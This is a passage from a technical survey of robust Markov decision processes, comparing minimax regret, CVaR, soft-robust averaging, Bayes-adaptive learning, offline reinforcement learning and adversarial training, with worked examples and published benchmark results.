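$$\mathrm{reg}_P(s,\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[g_P(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathrm{reg}_P(s',\pi)\Big].$$

The method first computes the optimal value function $V^*_P$ for every model $P$. Then, as in robust value iteration, in each state it finds the model with the highest regret for each action and chooses the action for which that regret is lowest.

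Rigter and colleagues state that this method finds the exact minimax-regret policy when the uncertainties are independent (an sa-rectangular set), but a small example contradicts that claim. A driver can take a ferry for 13 or drive to a junction for free. From the junction, one road costs 0 or 20 and the other costs 12 or 20, and all four combinations are plausible.

If she plans to take the first road, her maximum regret is 8, which occurs when the first road costs 20 and the second costs 12. The ferry's maximum regret is 13, because the first road might have been free. Driving therefore minimises her maximum regret. But the recursion gives driving a regret of 15, because it adds the 8 at the junction to a loss of 7 from not taking the ferry. These losses can't occur together, since the first requires the second road to cost 12 and the other requires both roads to cost 20. Under the recursion,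 the ferry therefore has the lower regret, and she takes it.

The regrets are dependent even though the costs here are independent, because the best alternative depends on roads the driver never takes. The error is like the one that rectangularity causes for the skipper.

For linked uncertainties, Rigter and colleagues have the agent choose a plan for the next $n$ steps, called an option, while nature must use one model for all of those steps. In the driver's problem, $n=2$ covers the whole trip and gives the correct regret of 8. The computed regret is an upper bound on the policy's true maximum regret, and doubling $n$ never raises the lowest bound the method can reach. But the optimisation problem for each state grows exponentially with $n$.

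They tested the method on three problems:

- **Medical treatment.** A doctor chooses among three treatments each day for patients who may respond differently.
- **Disaster rescue.** A rescuer crosses a grid in which the exact positions of swamps and obstacles are unknown.
- **Underwater glider.** A glider crosses part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6 am and 6 pm, with one model for each hour's forecast of the currents.

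The new method generally had lower maximum regret than the standard robust policy, the best policy for an average of the models, and an earlier approximation that compares only the immediate costs of actions. With longer options, it also had lower maximum regret than an exact search over deterministic stationary policies, because its plans can depend on the time step. The exact search did not solve the medical problems within ten minutes.

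Rigter and colleagues divided each method's maximum regret on a problem by the worst method's maximum regret on that problem. Across 250 medical problems, the average ranged from 0.50 for the best method to 0.91 for the worst. On 100 new models for each problem, the lowest average was 0.57, so some of the protection was lost on models outside the planning set.

Lutz and colleagues later compared a three-step version with their exact method, KAPS, which rules out groups of policies that cannot beat the best one found so far. The table gives the maximum regret each method reached within five minutes on some of their problems.

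| Problem | Best policy for the average model | Best of the policies optimal for one model | Three-step recursion | KAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster rescue, 32 states | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Disaster rescue, 100 states | 3.33 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Machine maintenance, 501 states | 63.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Frozen lake, 36 states | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Taxi, 501 states | 35.4 | 21.3 | 38.9 | 12.5 |

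The recursion matched KAPS on six of the 13 problems and did worse on the other seven. In the taxi problem it did worse than averaging the models. The comparison allowed only stationary policies, which removed the advantage of plans that depend on time. KAPS proved its answer optimal on nine problems.

### Preparing several policies

A rescue team may survey the ground before it sets out, but have time to rehearse only a few plans. Lutz and colleagues therefore let the planner prepare $k$ policies and pick one once she knows the model:

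$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;\min_{i}\;\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_i,P).$$

In all the test problems, adding the second policy reduced maximum regret the most. Two policies were enough to eliminate it in the frozen lake problem and a power-management problem.

Engelen and colleagues give an example in which an actuator, a device that moves part of a machine, slips by an unknown amount $p$ between 0 and 1. With calibration $c$, the actuator succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. A single calibration of 1/2 has a maximum regret of 1/4. Three evenly spaced calibrations reduce it to 1/16, and five reduce it to 1/64. These figures apply when the planner always picks the best of the prepared calibrations.

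### Regret against the current policy

A company that already has a working policy may care less about missing the best possible return than about making things worse. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, compare each new policy with the current one, $\pi_B$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;\big[R(\pi,P)-R(\pi_B,P)\big].$$

Keeping the current policy scores 0, so the best score is never negative. If the set contains the true model, the chosen policy is at least as good as the current one.

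The usual test is much stricter. It accepts a new policy only if its worst case beats the current policy's best case. Suppose both policies end with the same gamble, which pays 10 under one model and −10 under the other, but the new policy first earns a guaranteed 1, so it returns 11 or −9. The usual test rejects the new policy because −9 is less than 10, although the new policy is better by 1 in both models. It would also reject the current policy as a replacement for itself, because −10 is less than 10.

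The best policy may have to randomise. In another of their examples, there are two models and two possible changes, and each change improves the return by 1 in a different model and by nothing in the other. Neither change guarantees any improvement on its own, but choosing between them with a coin toss guarantees an expected improvement of 1/2.

Petrik and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets. Engelen and colleagues note that the original proof that comparing two given policies is hard restricted the policies, and they prove the result without that restriction. The problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP if the planner knows exactly what happens under the current policy's actions. Petrik and colleagues use this as an approximation, since a company usually has plenty of data on what it already does. The safety guarantee then depends on the estimates from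 that data being accurate.

In tests on a model of customers using a website, the approximation improved on the current policy even with little data, by changing only the actions whose effects were well known. Trusting the nominal model could produce a policy worse than the current one. In tests on a battery that buys and sells electricity, the approximation gave the best results in most cases.

This criterion can be so cautious about change that two owners with the same data make opposite choices. An owner who currently runs the faulty machine keeps running it because she cannot rule out losing 2 by switching to repairs, while one who currently repairs it keeps repairing because she cannot rule out losing 1.42 by switching.

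### When regret is too bold

Suppose one policy returns 5 in both of two models, while another returns 20 in the first and 0 in the second. The safe policy's maximum regret is 15 and the bold policy's is 5, so minimising maximum regret selects the bold policy. That is the wrong choice if a return of 0 means bankruptcy or death. Randomising hardly helps, because the mixture with the lowest maximum regret still takes the bold policy 75% of the time.

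Minimax regret can be defended on the grounds that the rewards understated how bad ruin is. If ruin is as bad as a return of −50, the bold policy's maximum regret is 55 and the planner chooses the safe policy. This is a fair defence, but someone then has to put a number on ruin, and any number above −10 would still favour the bold policy. The worst-case rule selects the safe policy whenever ruin's return is below 5, so the planner doesn't need to know how far below.

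Minimising maximum regret also takes no account of how likely each model is. With two policies, each better in one of two models, and a planner who doesn't randomise, it gives the same choice as treating the models as equally likely. If the first model's probability is only 10%, the bold policy earns 2 on average and the safe one earns 5, but the regret rule still selects the bold one. It can therefore give too much weight to unlikely opportunities, just as the worst-case rule gives too much weight to unlikely disasters.

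### Irrelevant options and changes of plan

The choice between two policies can also depend on a third that the planner would never use. Beukman and colleagues define regret relative to the best available action, so a new option can increase the regret of the existing policies in some models. Suppose a reckless policy becomes available that loses 100 in the first model and earns 18 in the second.

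| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Maximum regret before | Maximum regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Bold | 20 | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| Reckless | −100 | 18 | not available | 120 |

The planner now switches from the bold policy to the safe one. If she randomises, the bold policy's share falls from 75% to 10%, and she still never uses the reckless one. Adding the reckless policy would not change the ranking of the safe and bold policies under the worst-case rule or under an average over the models. In an MDP, the policy that minimises worst-case regret can therefore depend on which bad actions the modeller included.

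Minimising worst-case regret can also lead a planner to abandon a good plan halfway through. Beukman and colleagues consider an agent that must bet 100 on which of two models is true. Before betting, it sees a signal that is right 99% of the time. Following the signal gains it 98 on average in either model, while a perfectly informed agent would gain 100, so the plan's maximum regret is only 2.

The agent could instead see the signal first and then minimise maximum regret again. Both models are still possible, and the criterion does not take into account that one is far more likely. A bet on either model could have a regret of 200, so the agent tosses a coin, which has a regret of 100 in both, and ignores a nearly perfect signal. The worst-case rule can cause the same problem, as it did for the planner who gave up her hedge.

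## What is gained by weighting the models or by learning during use?

The agent in the last example ignored a signal that was right 99% of the time, because neither worst-case value nor worst-case regret depends on how likely each model is. A planner who has some idea of those likelihoods can give the more likely models more weight. She can also use a policy that learns about the true model while it runs.

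### Mixing the nominal case and the worst case

Xu and Mannor score a policy by a weighted sum of its nominal and worst-case returns,

$$\lambda\,R(\pi,\hat P)+(1-\lambda)\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}R(\pi,P),$$

where $\hat P$ is the nominal model and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. In the workshop, running the machine scores $7.4+1.8\lambda$ and repairing it scores $8.1+0.45\lambda$. The owner therefore runs it if she gives the nominal model a weight of more than about 52%.

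If only the rewards are uncertain, their method finds the best policy for every $\lambda$ in one computation. Because the return is linear in the rewards, the weighted sum equals the worst case over a smaller uncertainty set, obtained by moving every reward a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its nominal value. At $\lambda=0.5$, for example, each reward's interval is half as wide.

Xu and Mannor tried this on a machine that wears out in stages. At each stage the owner either replaces it at a known price or keeps running it at an uncertain cost, and the uncertainty grows with wear. Moving from the best nominal policy to the robust one raises the nominal cost from 16.79 to 18.76 and lowers the worst-case cost from 29.28 to 25.68. On average, each extra unit of nominal cost reduces the worst-case cost by about 1.8 units.

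That rate can change along the curve, but only in one direction, because the planner can always randomise between two policies. The same gain in protection sacrifices the least nominal performance near the nominal end and the most near the robust end, so the last step to full robustness is the most likely not to be worth taking. Xu and Mannor also drew 300 random sets of running costs. Policies near the nominal end had low average costs but did worse under a score that penalised high costs heavily.

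When the transitions are uncertain, the return is no longer linear in the unknowns, and the best compromise may depend on the past. In an example adapted from Xu and Mannor, a traveller takes one of two roads with equal probability. The first leads to a reward of 10 in the nominal model but to a junction in the worst case. The second always leads to the junction. At the junction, she can choose a certain reward of 5 or a gamble that gives a reward of 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case.

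Suppose the nominal and worst cases count equally. If she reaches the junction by the second road, the gamble scores $8+4=12$ and the sure option $5+5=10$, so she gambles. If she gets there by the first road, the nominal model must be wrong, since in that model she would already have the prize. Only the worst case then matters, so she takes the 5. This plan returns 9 in the nominal case and 4.5 in the worst case, a total of 13.5, while the best plan without memory totals 13. Xu and Mannor conclude that this dependence on history makes the general problem intractable.

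### Averaging over the models

A planner with a list of models and a probability $w_m$ for each can maximise the average return,

$$W(\pi)=\sum_m w_m\,R(\pi,P_m).$$

*Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018) calls an objective of this kind soft-robust. Putting more weight on the pessimistic models makes the policy more cautious. If all the weight is on one model, the policy loses its protection against errors in that model.

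The average return across models can differ from the return in the averaged model. Suppose the skipper earns 1 only if she docks on two days running, and both landings need a west wind. The daily probability of a west wind is 0.2 in one model and 0.8 in the other, and the models are equally likely. She succeeds with probability 0.04 in the first model and 0.64 in the second, which averages 0.34. If a planner averages the models first, the probability of a west wind is 0.5 and the probability of success is only 0.25. If the two landings need opposite winds, the averaged model still gives 0.25, but the correct probability is 0.16.

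Working with the separate models is harder. Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues note in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models* that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even among policies that depend only on the state and the time. Their method first finds the best policy for each model separately, which gives an upper bound on the average value. It then fixes actions one at a time to be the same in every model, and drops any branch whose bound falls below the value of the best policy found so far.

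This method was tested on 480 machine-maintenance problems, none with more than eight states. In five minutes it came within 1% of the best average on 409 of them, while two methods that relied on a general integer-programming solver did so on 50. Steimle and colleagues also found that the planner gained little over solving the averaged model when the models were similar, but could gain a lot when they differed greatly. The choice of whether to maximise the average, a percentile or the worst case mattered less when the models were similar.

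### Averaging over the worst models

The average can hide a disaster in an unlikely model. A compromise is the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which averages only over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the models, by probability:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\min_q\Big\{\sum_m q_m R(\pi,P_m):\;0\le q_m\le \frac{w_m}{\alpha},\;\sum_m q_m=1\Big\}.$$

Nature may change the models' probabilities, but it can't multiply any by more than $1/\alpha$. As *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) points out, $\alpha=1$ gives the plain average, and the objective approaches the worst-case rule as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result for chance outcomes within a single MDP, which the earlier two-coin example illustrated.

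The bold policy from the earlier table returns 10 in model A and 0.9 in model B, and the safe one returns 1 in both. If B has a probability of 3%, the worst 5% of cases are made up of B and two percentage points of A. The bold policy averages

$$\frac{0.03\times0.9+0.02\times10}{0.05}=4.54$$

over them, and the planner chooses it. If B has a probability of 6%, the worst 5% lie entirely in B, and she chooses the safe policy.

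The percentile criterion led to the same choices, but it doesn't depend on how large the losses in the tail are. If the bold policy lost 1,000 in B, and B had a probability of 3%, the policy's return at the 95% level would still be 10, while its average return over the worst 5% would be −596.

*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) scores a policy by $(1-\lambda)$ times its average over all the models plus $\lambda$ times its CVaR. It also proves that the best policy for this objective may have to randomise or use memory.

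As in the two-coin example, applying CVaR at every step is more pessimistic than applying it once to the total. In a similar two-step example from Rigter, the worst half of the outcomes have an average cost of 3, while taking the worst half at each step gives a cost of 4. Taking the worst half at each of ten such steps would count only one outcome in 1,024.

Uncertainty about the model compounds in the same way. Suppose the skipper's two landings need opposite winds and $p$ is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The route is worth 1 in both models, so its average over the worse half is 1. If the planner takes the worse half separately at each landing, each landing is worth 0.2 and the route is worth 0.4, the same as under the rectangular relaxation, even though the planner started with probabilities for the models.

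### What an agent gains by learning

So far the planner has chosen a weighting in advance. An agent with memory can also work out which model it is in, as the skipper could when the wind always blew from the same direction.

Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with the same structure that shows how much this can help. On every other step, an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, and the agent then returns to the start. Two models are plausible, and the good action in one is the bad action in the other.

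With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing correctly earns $0.9+0.9^3+0.9^5+\dots=4.74$. The best stationary policy tosses a coin every time and earns half of that, 2.37, in both models. A policy that tosses a coin only once can see from the result which action is good and use it from then on. It earns

$$0.9\Big(\tfrac12+\frac{0.81}{1-0.81}\Big)=4.29$$

in both models. Not knowing the model now costs only 0.45.

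As with the wind, the gain in the guarantee disappears if we make the set convex by adding the models in between. In one of those models, each action succeeds half the time, so every policy earns 2.37.

The agent still gains from learning in the other models. Let the first action succeed with any fixed probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. After its one coin toss, the agent keeps the action it tried if that action succeeded and switches for good if it failed. Each later attempt succeeds with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is at least one half. This policy earns 2.37 when $p=0.5$ and 3.60 when $p=0.9$. Tossing a coin every time earns 2.37 for every $p$. The two policies are equal under the worst-case rule, although the one that learns earns more for every $p$ except 0.5.

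### Bayes-adaptive policies

To choose among policies that learn, a planner can maximise the average return under a prior over models. The agent's belief $b$, its current probability distribution over the models, becomes part of the state. The best value then satisfies

$$v(s,b)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P_b(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s',b')\big],$$

where $P_b$ averages the transition probabilities over the belief, and $b'$ is the belief after Bayes' rule has taken the latest transition into account. This is an ordinary MDP with a much larger state space, and its name is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. An unfamiliar action can be worth taking for what it does to $b'$. As Rigter explains, the agent explores only when that raises its expected return over the whole problem.

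The larger state space is the main difficulty. With one unknown success probability and a uniform prior, the belief depends only on the numbers of successes and failures, so up to 100 attempts can produce 5,151 different beliefs. With ten unknown probabilities, the same number of attempts can produce more than $10^{22}$. Rigter writes that exact methods can handle only the smallest problems. Approximate methods simulate many possible futures, drawing one model from the current belief for each simulation.

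*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) compares caution with learning in a simple problem. An agent has 100 turns and two actions. The first action succeeds half the time and appears many times in the data, while the second never appears.

A worst-case planner has to allow for the second action never succeeding, so it always takes the first and expects 50 successes. Suppose another agent tries the second action ten times and keeps it only if it succeeds at least six times. If the second action never works, this agent expects 45 successes. If it works 90% of the time, the agent expects about 90. Averaged over a uniform prior, it expects about 60. Ni and colleagues ran their own version of this test and found that the learning agent did slightly worse than a cautious one when the untried action was bad, and much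 better when it was good.

A cautious policy can also prolong the uncertainty that justified its caution, because it never produces data about the actions it avoids. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) illustrates this with machine records. If a cautious operator replaces machines early, even a very large dataset contains little information about how worn machines behave.

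### The evidence from offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset, without trying anything out while it trains. Most methods are deliberately pessimistic about actions that are rare in the data, because otherwise the agent tends to pick the actions whose value it has overestimated most. Ni and colleagues asked how well an agent could do without that pessimism.

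The NEUBAY method trains 100 neural networks to predict what happens next and treats them as equally likely models. It then trains a policy with a memory on simulated runs. Each run uses one network throughout, so the policy can learn which one is in use. NEUBAY does not penalize unfamiliar actions, but it ends a run when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset.

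Most earlier methods keep simulated runs short, because prediction errors build up. But a short run relies heavily on the agent's own estimate of the final state's value, so overestimating that value does more harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. NEUBAY's longer runs often lasted hundreds of steps. When Ni and colleagues ended runs at a much lower level of disagreement, scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets.

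NEUBAY was tested on 33 datasets from simulated robots. The table compares its average normalised scores with those of the best pessimistic method that also learns a model.

| Task | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL data | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL data | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

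NEUBAY is behind in every row, and in the maze it scores less than half as much. However, it had the best average score on seven individual datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. The quality of the data explains much of the pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets that covered a moderate range of situations, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets that covered a narrow range.

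Ni and colleagues tested caution more directly by lowering NEUBAY's simulated reward wherever its networks disagreed, changing nothing else. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, a small penalty made almost no difference, while the largest one lowered the average score from 80.1 to 57.4. Heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on 6 of the test's 8 low-quality datasets.

On a few datasets, though, caution raised the score substantially, from 54.2 to 105.8 on one dataset for a hopping robot, from 24.5 to 48.2 on another, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on a pen-handling task. Each needed a different penalty. In the maze, where NEUBAY was weakest, penalties worsened its results, so too little caution can't fully explain its poor performance there.

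Memory didn't always help either. Without it, NEUBAY's average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL walking and running tasks but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on the NeoRL ones. On the four maze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. NEUBAY's success therefore comes partly from averaging over models and partly from learning during use, in proportions that vary by task.

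These scores also somewhat overstate how well the method would do in practice, because Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing the finished policy in the true environment, which someone with only a dataset can't do. They note that this is common practice, including for the methods they compare against. Training took about ten hours for each repetition on one dataset, six for the networks and more than four for the policy. For safety-critical uses, they suggest putting the penalties back.

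Chenreddy and Delage propose a less crude form of pessimism. A common pessimistic method trains several estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest one for each action separately. Suppose one estimate values two actions at 10 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 10. The common method values both actions at 0, though choosing between them by coin toss is worth 5 on average under either estimate. Chenreddy and Delage replace the separate minimums with a set that preserves the links between actions' values, much as an s-rectangular set does for transition probabilities, and report more robust policies.

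### When the prior is wrong

A Bayes-adaptive policy does well on average if the prior is right, but it has no guarantee in any particular model. In the two-action problem, it may give up several of the 50 successes that the cautious agent could expect. The uniform prior may also be too optimistic. People often avoid an action because they know it is dangerous, so its absence from the data can be evidence that it is harmful.

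*Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2019) argues that any belief spread over several models is in a sense wrong, since only one of them is true. It therefore seeks policies that learn, but evaluates them by applying a cautious measure, such as CVaR, to their returns across a finite list of models.

Even moderate caution of this kind can stop an agent from learning. Suppose the agent with 100 turns maximises its average over the worst half of the models. Under the uniform prior, that average can't exceed its average over the models in which the untried action succeeds less than half the time. The familiar action is better in all of those models, so no policy can score above 50. The agent gets 50 by never trying the other action, as the worst-case planner does.

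## When is full worst-case caution justified?

An agent can learn about its environment only if past outcomes help predict future ones. If transitions change between visits, or an opponent controls them, much of the benefit of learning disappears and a rectangular set may describe the problem correctly. Such a set can also help a planner who doubts her assumptions or wants a lower bound on what a policy will earn.

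### Transitions that change between visits

Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* studies an opponent that may pick a new model from $\mathcal{U}$ at every step. How much harm it can do depends on what it knows when it picks. In the last section's example, an agent repeatedly chose between two actions, and the good action in one model was the bad one in the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, its best guarantees are:

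| When nature picks the model | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 4.29 |
| At every step, before the agent acts | 2.37 |
| At every step, after the agent acts | 0 |

If nature can switch between attempts, an earlier success is no evidence about the next attempt, so the agent has to toss a coin every time instead of learning from the first toss. If nature also sees the agent's action before choosing, every attempt fails.

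The rectangular relaxation adds no pessimism when nature sees the current state before choosing a model. Grand-Clément also proves that some stationary policy is then always optimal, even if the uncertainty set is coupled. The planner's problem is therefore easier than when nature must fix one model from a coupled set, even though nature is stronger.

With an s-rectangular set, a stationary policy has the same worst-case value whether nature picks a model once or picks again before every action. Against such a policy, nature faces an ordinary MDP, so it does best by making the same choice on every visit to a state. If the set is also convex, the best guarantee over all policies, including those with memory, is the same in both cases. The set in the table isn't convex, so the agent can earn more when the model is fixed. For sa-rectangular sets, the two guarantees agree without convexity, even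 if nature sees the action.

With a coupled set, switching can do much more harm. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a process with two states earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One model always sends it to the first state, the other to the second, and any mixture of the two is plausible. If nature alternates between the models, the process moves at every step and earns nothing. With a fixed mixture and a discount factor of 0.9, it earns at least 4.99.

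If nature must choose before it knows the current state, the links can still protect the planner. In the earlier hedging example, the best guarantee is still 1/4 if nature picks $p$ without knowing the state, but it falls to 0 if nature sees the state first. Over many steps, nature must act on its beliefs about the current state, and the planner's best policy may change over time. In one example, a policy that changes over time guarantees 5/16, while the best stationary policy guarantees 3/10.

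Changing probabilities alone don't justify full worst-case caution. Suppose the probability of a west wind is drawn independently each day from the same distribution. The skipper's route with two landings that need opposite winds is still worth 1 on average. It falls to the relaxation's value of 0.4 only if the probabilities are unfavorable to her on both days. An opponent or a seasonal shift could cause that, but independent random variation would not do so systematically.

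### Training against an opponent

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning applies the same idea to problems too large for the robust Bellman equation. One neural network controls a robot, and a second, the adversary, disturbs it at every step, for example by pushing it with a limited force. The two networks train against each other on

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi,\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t,w_t)\Big],$$

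where $w_t$ is the disturbance that the adversary's policy $\mu$ picks in state $s_t$. A push in one state places no limit on the push in another, so the disturbances are rectangular. But training may not find the most harmful adversary, so the result comes with no guarantee.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, measured how much this training worsens performance when nothing disturbs the robot. The first task was to balance a pole on a cart, and they trained each method 20 times. Performance is reported as a cost, so lower is better.

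| Training | Cost when undisturbed | Cost under a constant force of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.61 | 28.8 |
| Standard adversary | 0.59 | 28.5 |
| Adversary replaces 10% of actions | 4.24 | 43.3 |
| Adversary has a 10% weight in every action | 8.17 | 34.7 |
| Regulated adversary | 1.91 | 34.1 |

Training against the standard adversary made almost no difference. Training against either of the two adversaries that interfered with actions raised the cost without a disturbance many times over. The resulting policies also did worse under the force, which was larger than any the force-applying adversaries could use in training. Lee and Lee's method regulates the adversary by scoring it on the cost it causes divided by the square of the force it uses, so doubling the force raises the score only if it more than quadruples the cost.

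On a harder task with two linked poles, training with the regulated adversary reduced the undisturbed cost to 0.08, about a thirtieth of the cost after training without an adversary. Under a force of 4, its policies let the poles fall in 8% of trials, while each of the five main alternatives did so in at least 54%. The best nominal policy has the lowest possible cost in the nominal model, so training without an adversary evidently failed to find it. These comparisons therefore reflect both the performance lost to caution and how well each method trains.

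An unrestricted adversary can also keep knocking the robot over, which teaches it little. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, limit the adversary when the robot is already unstable. This improved the training of a simulated two-legged runner, while attacking harder in those moments destabilised it. When they trained a new adversary against each finished policy, the runner scored 300 with their full method and 258 with standard adversarial training. Scores varied by about 50 between the five training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

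The strength of the disturbance matters too. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained against one fixed strength handled that strength well, but did much worse against far weaker or stronger attacks. Training against an adversary that adapted its strength produced better results, including when nothing disturbed the agent. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) also reports a method that beat its baselines with and without disturbances. Making an agent robust to an opponent therefore doesn't reduce its undisturbed performance by a fixed amount.

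### Extra models as a safety margin

A planner may prefer a rectangular set because she doubts the links between uncertainties in different states that she would otherwise assume. When a headland sheltered the skipper's second landing, her coupled set gave a worst-case value of 1 for a route worth 0.7. The rectangular relaxation gave only 0.4, which was a valid lower bound.

But the planner doesn't choose the size of this margin. Suppose the skipper instead allows her assumed link to be wrong by at most $\varepsilon$:

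$$|p_2-(1-p_1)|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success probabilities at the two landings, each still between 0.2 and 0.8. For $\varepsilon$ up to 0.6, the route's guarantee is $1-\varepsilon$. The true probabilities were 0.4 and 0.3, so the link was wrong by 0.3, and allowing for exactly that error gives the correct value of 0.7. The relaxation allows for an error of 0.6, whether or not she has any reason to expect one so large. Choosing $\varepsilon$ requires judgement, and the set is still coupled, but at least she can see what she is guarding against.

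If both landings need a west wind, the relaxation adds no margin. It also can't protect her against a range that is wrong, because it recombines values from her ranges without widening them. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the route is worth 0.3, less than the guaranteed 0.4.

The same problem arises with a wrong prior. In the earlier 100-state example, separate 95% intervals allowed for a shortfall of 9.8 successes, although independent errors required less than 1. Suppose a biased prior makes every estimate 0.05 too high on average, which raises the estimated total by 5. The lower bound still almost always holds, because the unused allowance covers the bias. With only one state and the same bias, the bound fails about 17% of the time. The planner has the same reason to doubt her prior in both problems, but she gets far more protection with 100 states.

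### A certificate for any policy

A rectangular set can be useful even if the planner doesn't use it to choose her policy. Whenever the set contains the true model, any policy's worst-case value over the set is a lower bound on its true value. She can therefore find a policy by averaging over models, minimising regret or training a neural network, and then compute its worst-case value as a certificate. For a stationary policy, this only requires solving an ordinary MDP in which nature is the decision-maker. Shahri Majarshin, Marandi and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for costs in *A data-driven robust approach to a problem of optimal replacement in maintenance*.

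In the workshop example, running the machine is certified to give an expected return of at least 7.4. An owner who needs at least 7 can therefore run it and keep the higher nominal return of 9.2, even though the robust policy is to repair it.

A policy with a low certificate can still be good. In the hedging example, accepting the bet half the time guarantees 1/4 over the coupled set but has a certificate of −1/4. The bound can be even looser for policies that learn. To evaluate such a policy with the Bellman equation, the planner adds the agent's memory to the state, which lets nature change the model after the agent has learned. The agent that learns from one coin toss earns 4.29 in both models, but its certificate is 0.45, the value of that toss. If an opponent really can switch models, 0.45 is the correct worst case.

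### How large a set works best for bus engines?

Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust Decision-Making Under Risk and Ambiguity*, chose the size of an uncertainty set by testing how well the resulting policies performed. They used John Rust's 1987 economic model of a manager who decides each month whether to replace a bus's engine or just maintain it. Maintenance costs rise with the miles driven since the last replacement, and the manager is unsure how fast those miles will accumulate.

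Each set contains the distributions within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the estimate. Its nominal confidence level ranges from 0, which gives the nominal policy, to 1, which allows every distribution over the possible monthly mileages. Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the maintenance and replacement costs above Rust's estimates because mileage otherwise had little effect on the decision.

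Researchers first built policies from Rust's data. If the true distribution was the worst one in the 95% set, the nominal policy performed about 14% worse than forecast. But the 95% robust policy beat the nominal policy only if the true distribution was at least as bad as the worst case in the 50% set. For the 50% robust policy, that threshold was the worst case in the 20% set.

The robust policies keep old engines longer. At 75,000 miles, the 95% policy keeps the engine 43% of the time, compared with 25% for the nominal policy. A manager who expects heavy use also expects a new engine to become costly sooner, which makes replacement less attractive.

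For the main test, Blesch and Eisenhauer laid a grid over the possible mileage distributions and treated each point in turn as the true distribution. At each point they drew 100 samples of 55 observations, built policies at confidence levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and simulated each policy under the true distribution. They compared the average results across the points and interpolated between the confidence levels.

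| Criterion | Best confidence level |
|---|---|
| Best performance at the worst point | 0.36 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.1 |
| Best average over all points | 0 (nominal policy) |

The nominal policy came last in the worst case, so robust policies helped there. But the 10% policy beat the nominal policy in only part of the grid, mainly where monthly increases of 5,000 miles were common and increases of 10,000 were rare.

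Even for worst-case performance, the best confidence level was far below the usual 95%. One reason is that a bad environment also produces bad data, which makes the estimate more pessimistic even without an uncertainty set. In the extreme case where every transition is certain, the data show the true transitions, so the nominal policy is already optimal. Rectangularity may also have favoured small uncertainty sets. The same mileage distribution applies to every bus, but the robust calculation allows the worst-case distribution to differ at each mileage, as Blesch and Eisenhauer acknowledge.

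A 36% set is too small to give a useful certificate, because it usually does not contain the true distribution. A planner can use a small set to choose a policy and a 95% set to certify it.

### Maintenance with misleading data

Shahri Majarshin and colleagues tested robust policies for a machine part that wears out over 30 months. Each month the owner can replace the part for 17 or leave it in place. A new part costs nothing to operate, while a failed one costs 36 a month. The researchers computed policies from 3,000 noisy observations and then evaluated them with the true transition probabilities. In some tests, the average time to failure estimated from the data was about 10% too long.

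| Part | Robust policy compared with nominal: accurate data | Robust policy compared with nominal: misleading data |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile | Costs 6% more, standard deviation about 70% lower | Cheaper and less variable, except at confidence levels above about 90% |
| Moderate | Costs up to 8% more, standard deviation 11% lower | Costs differ by less than 0.8% |
| Sturdy | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |

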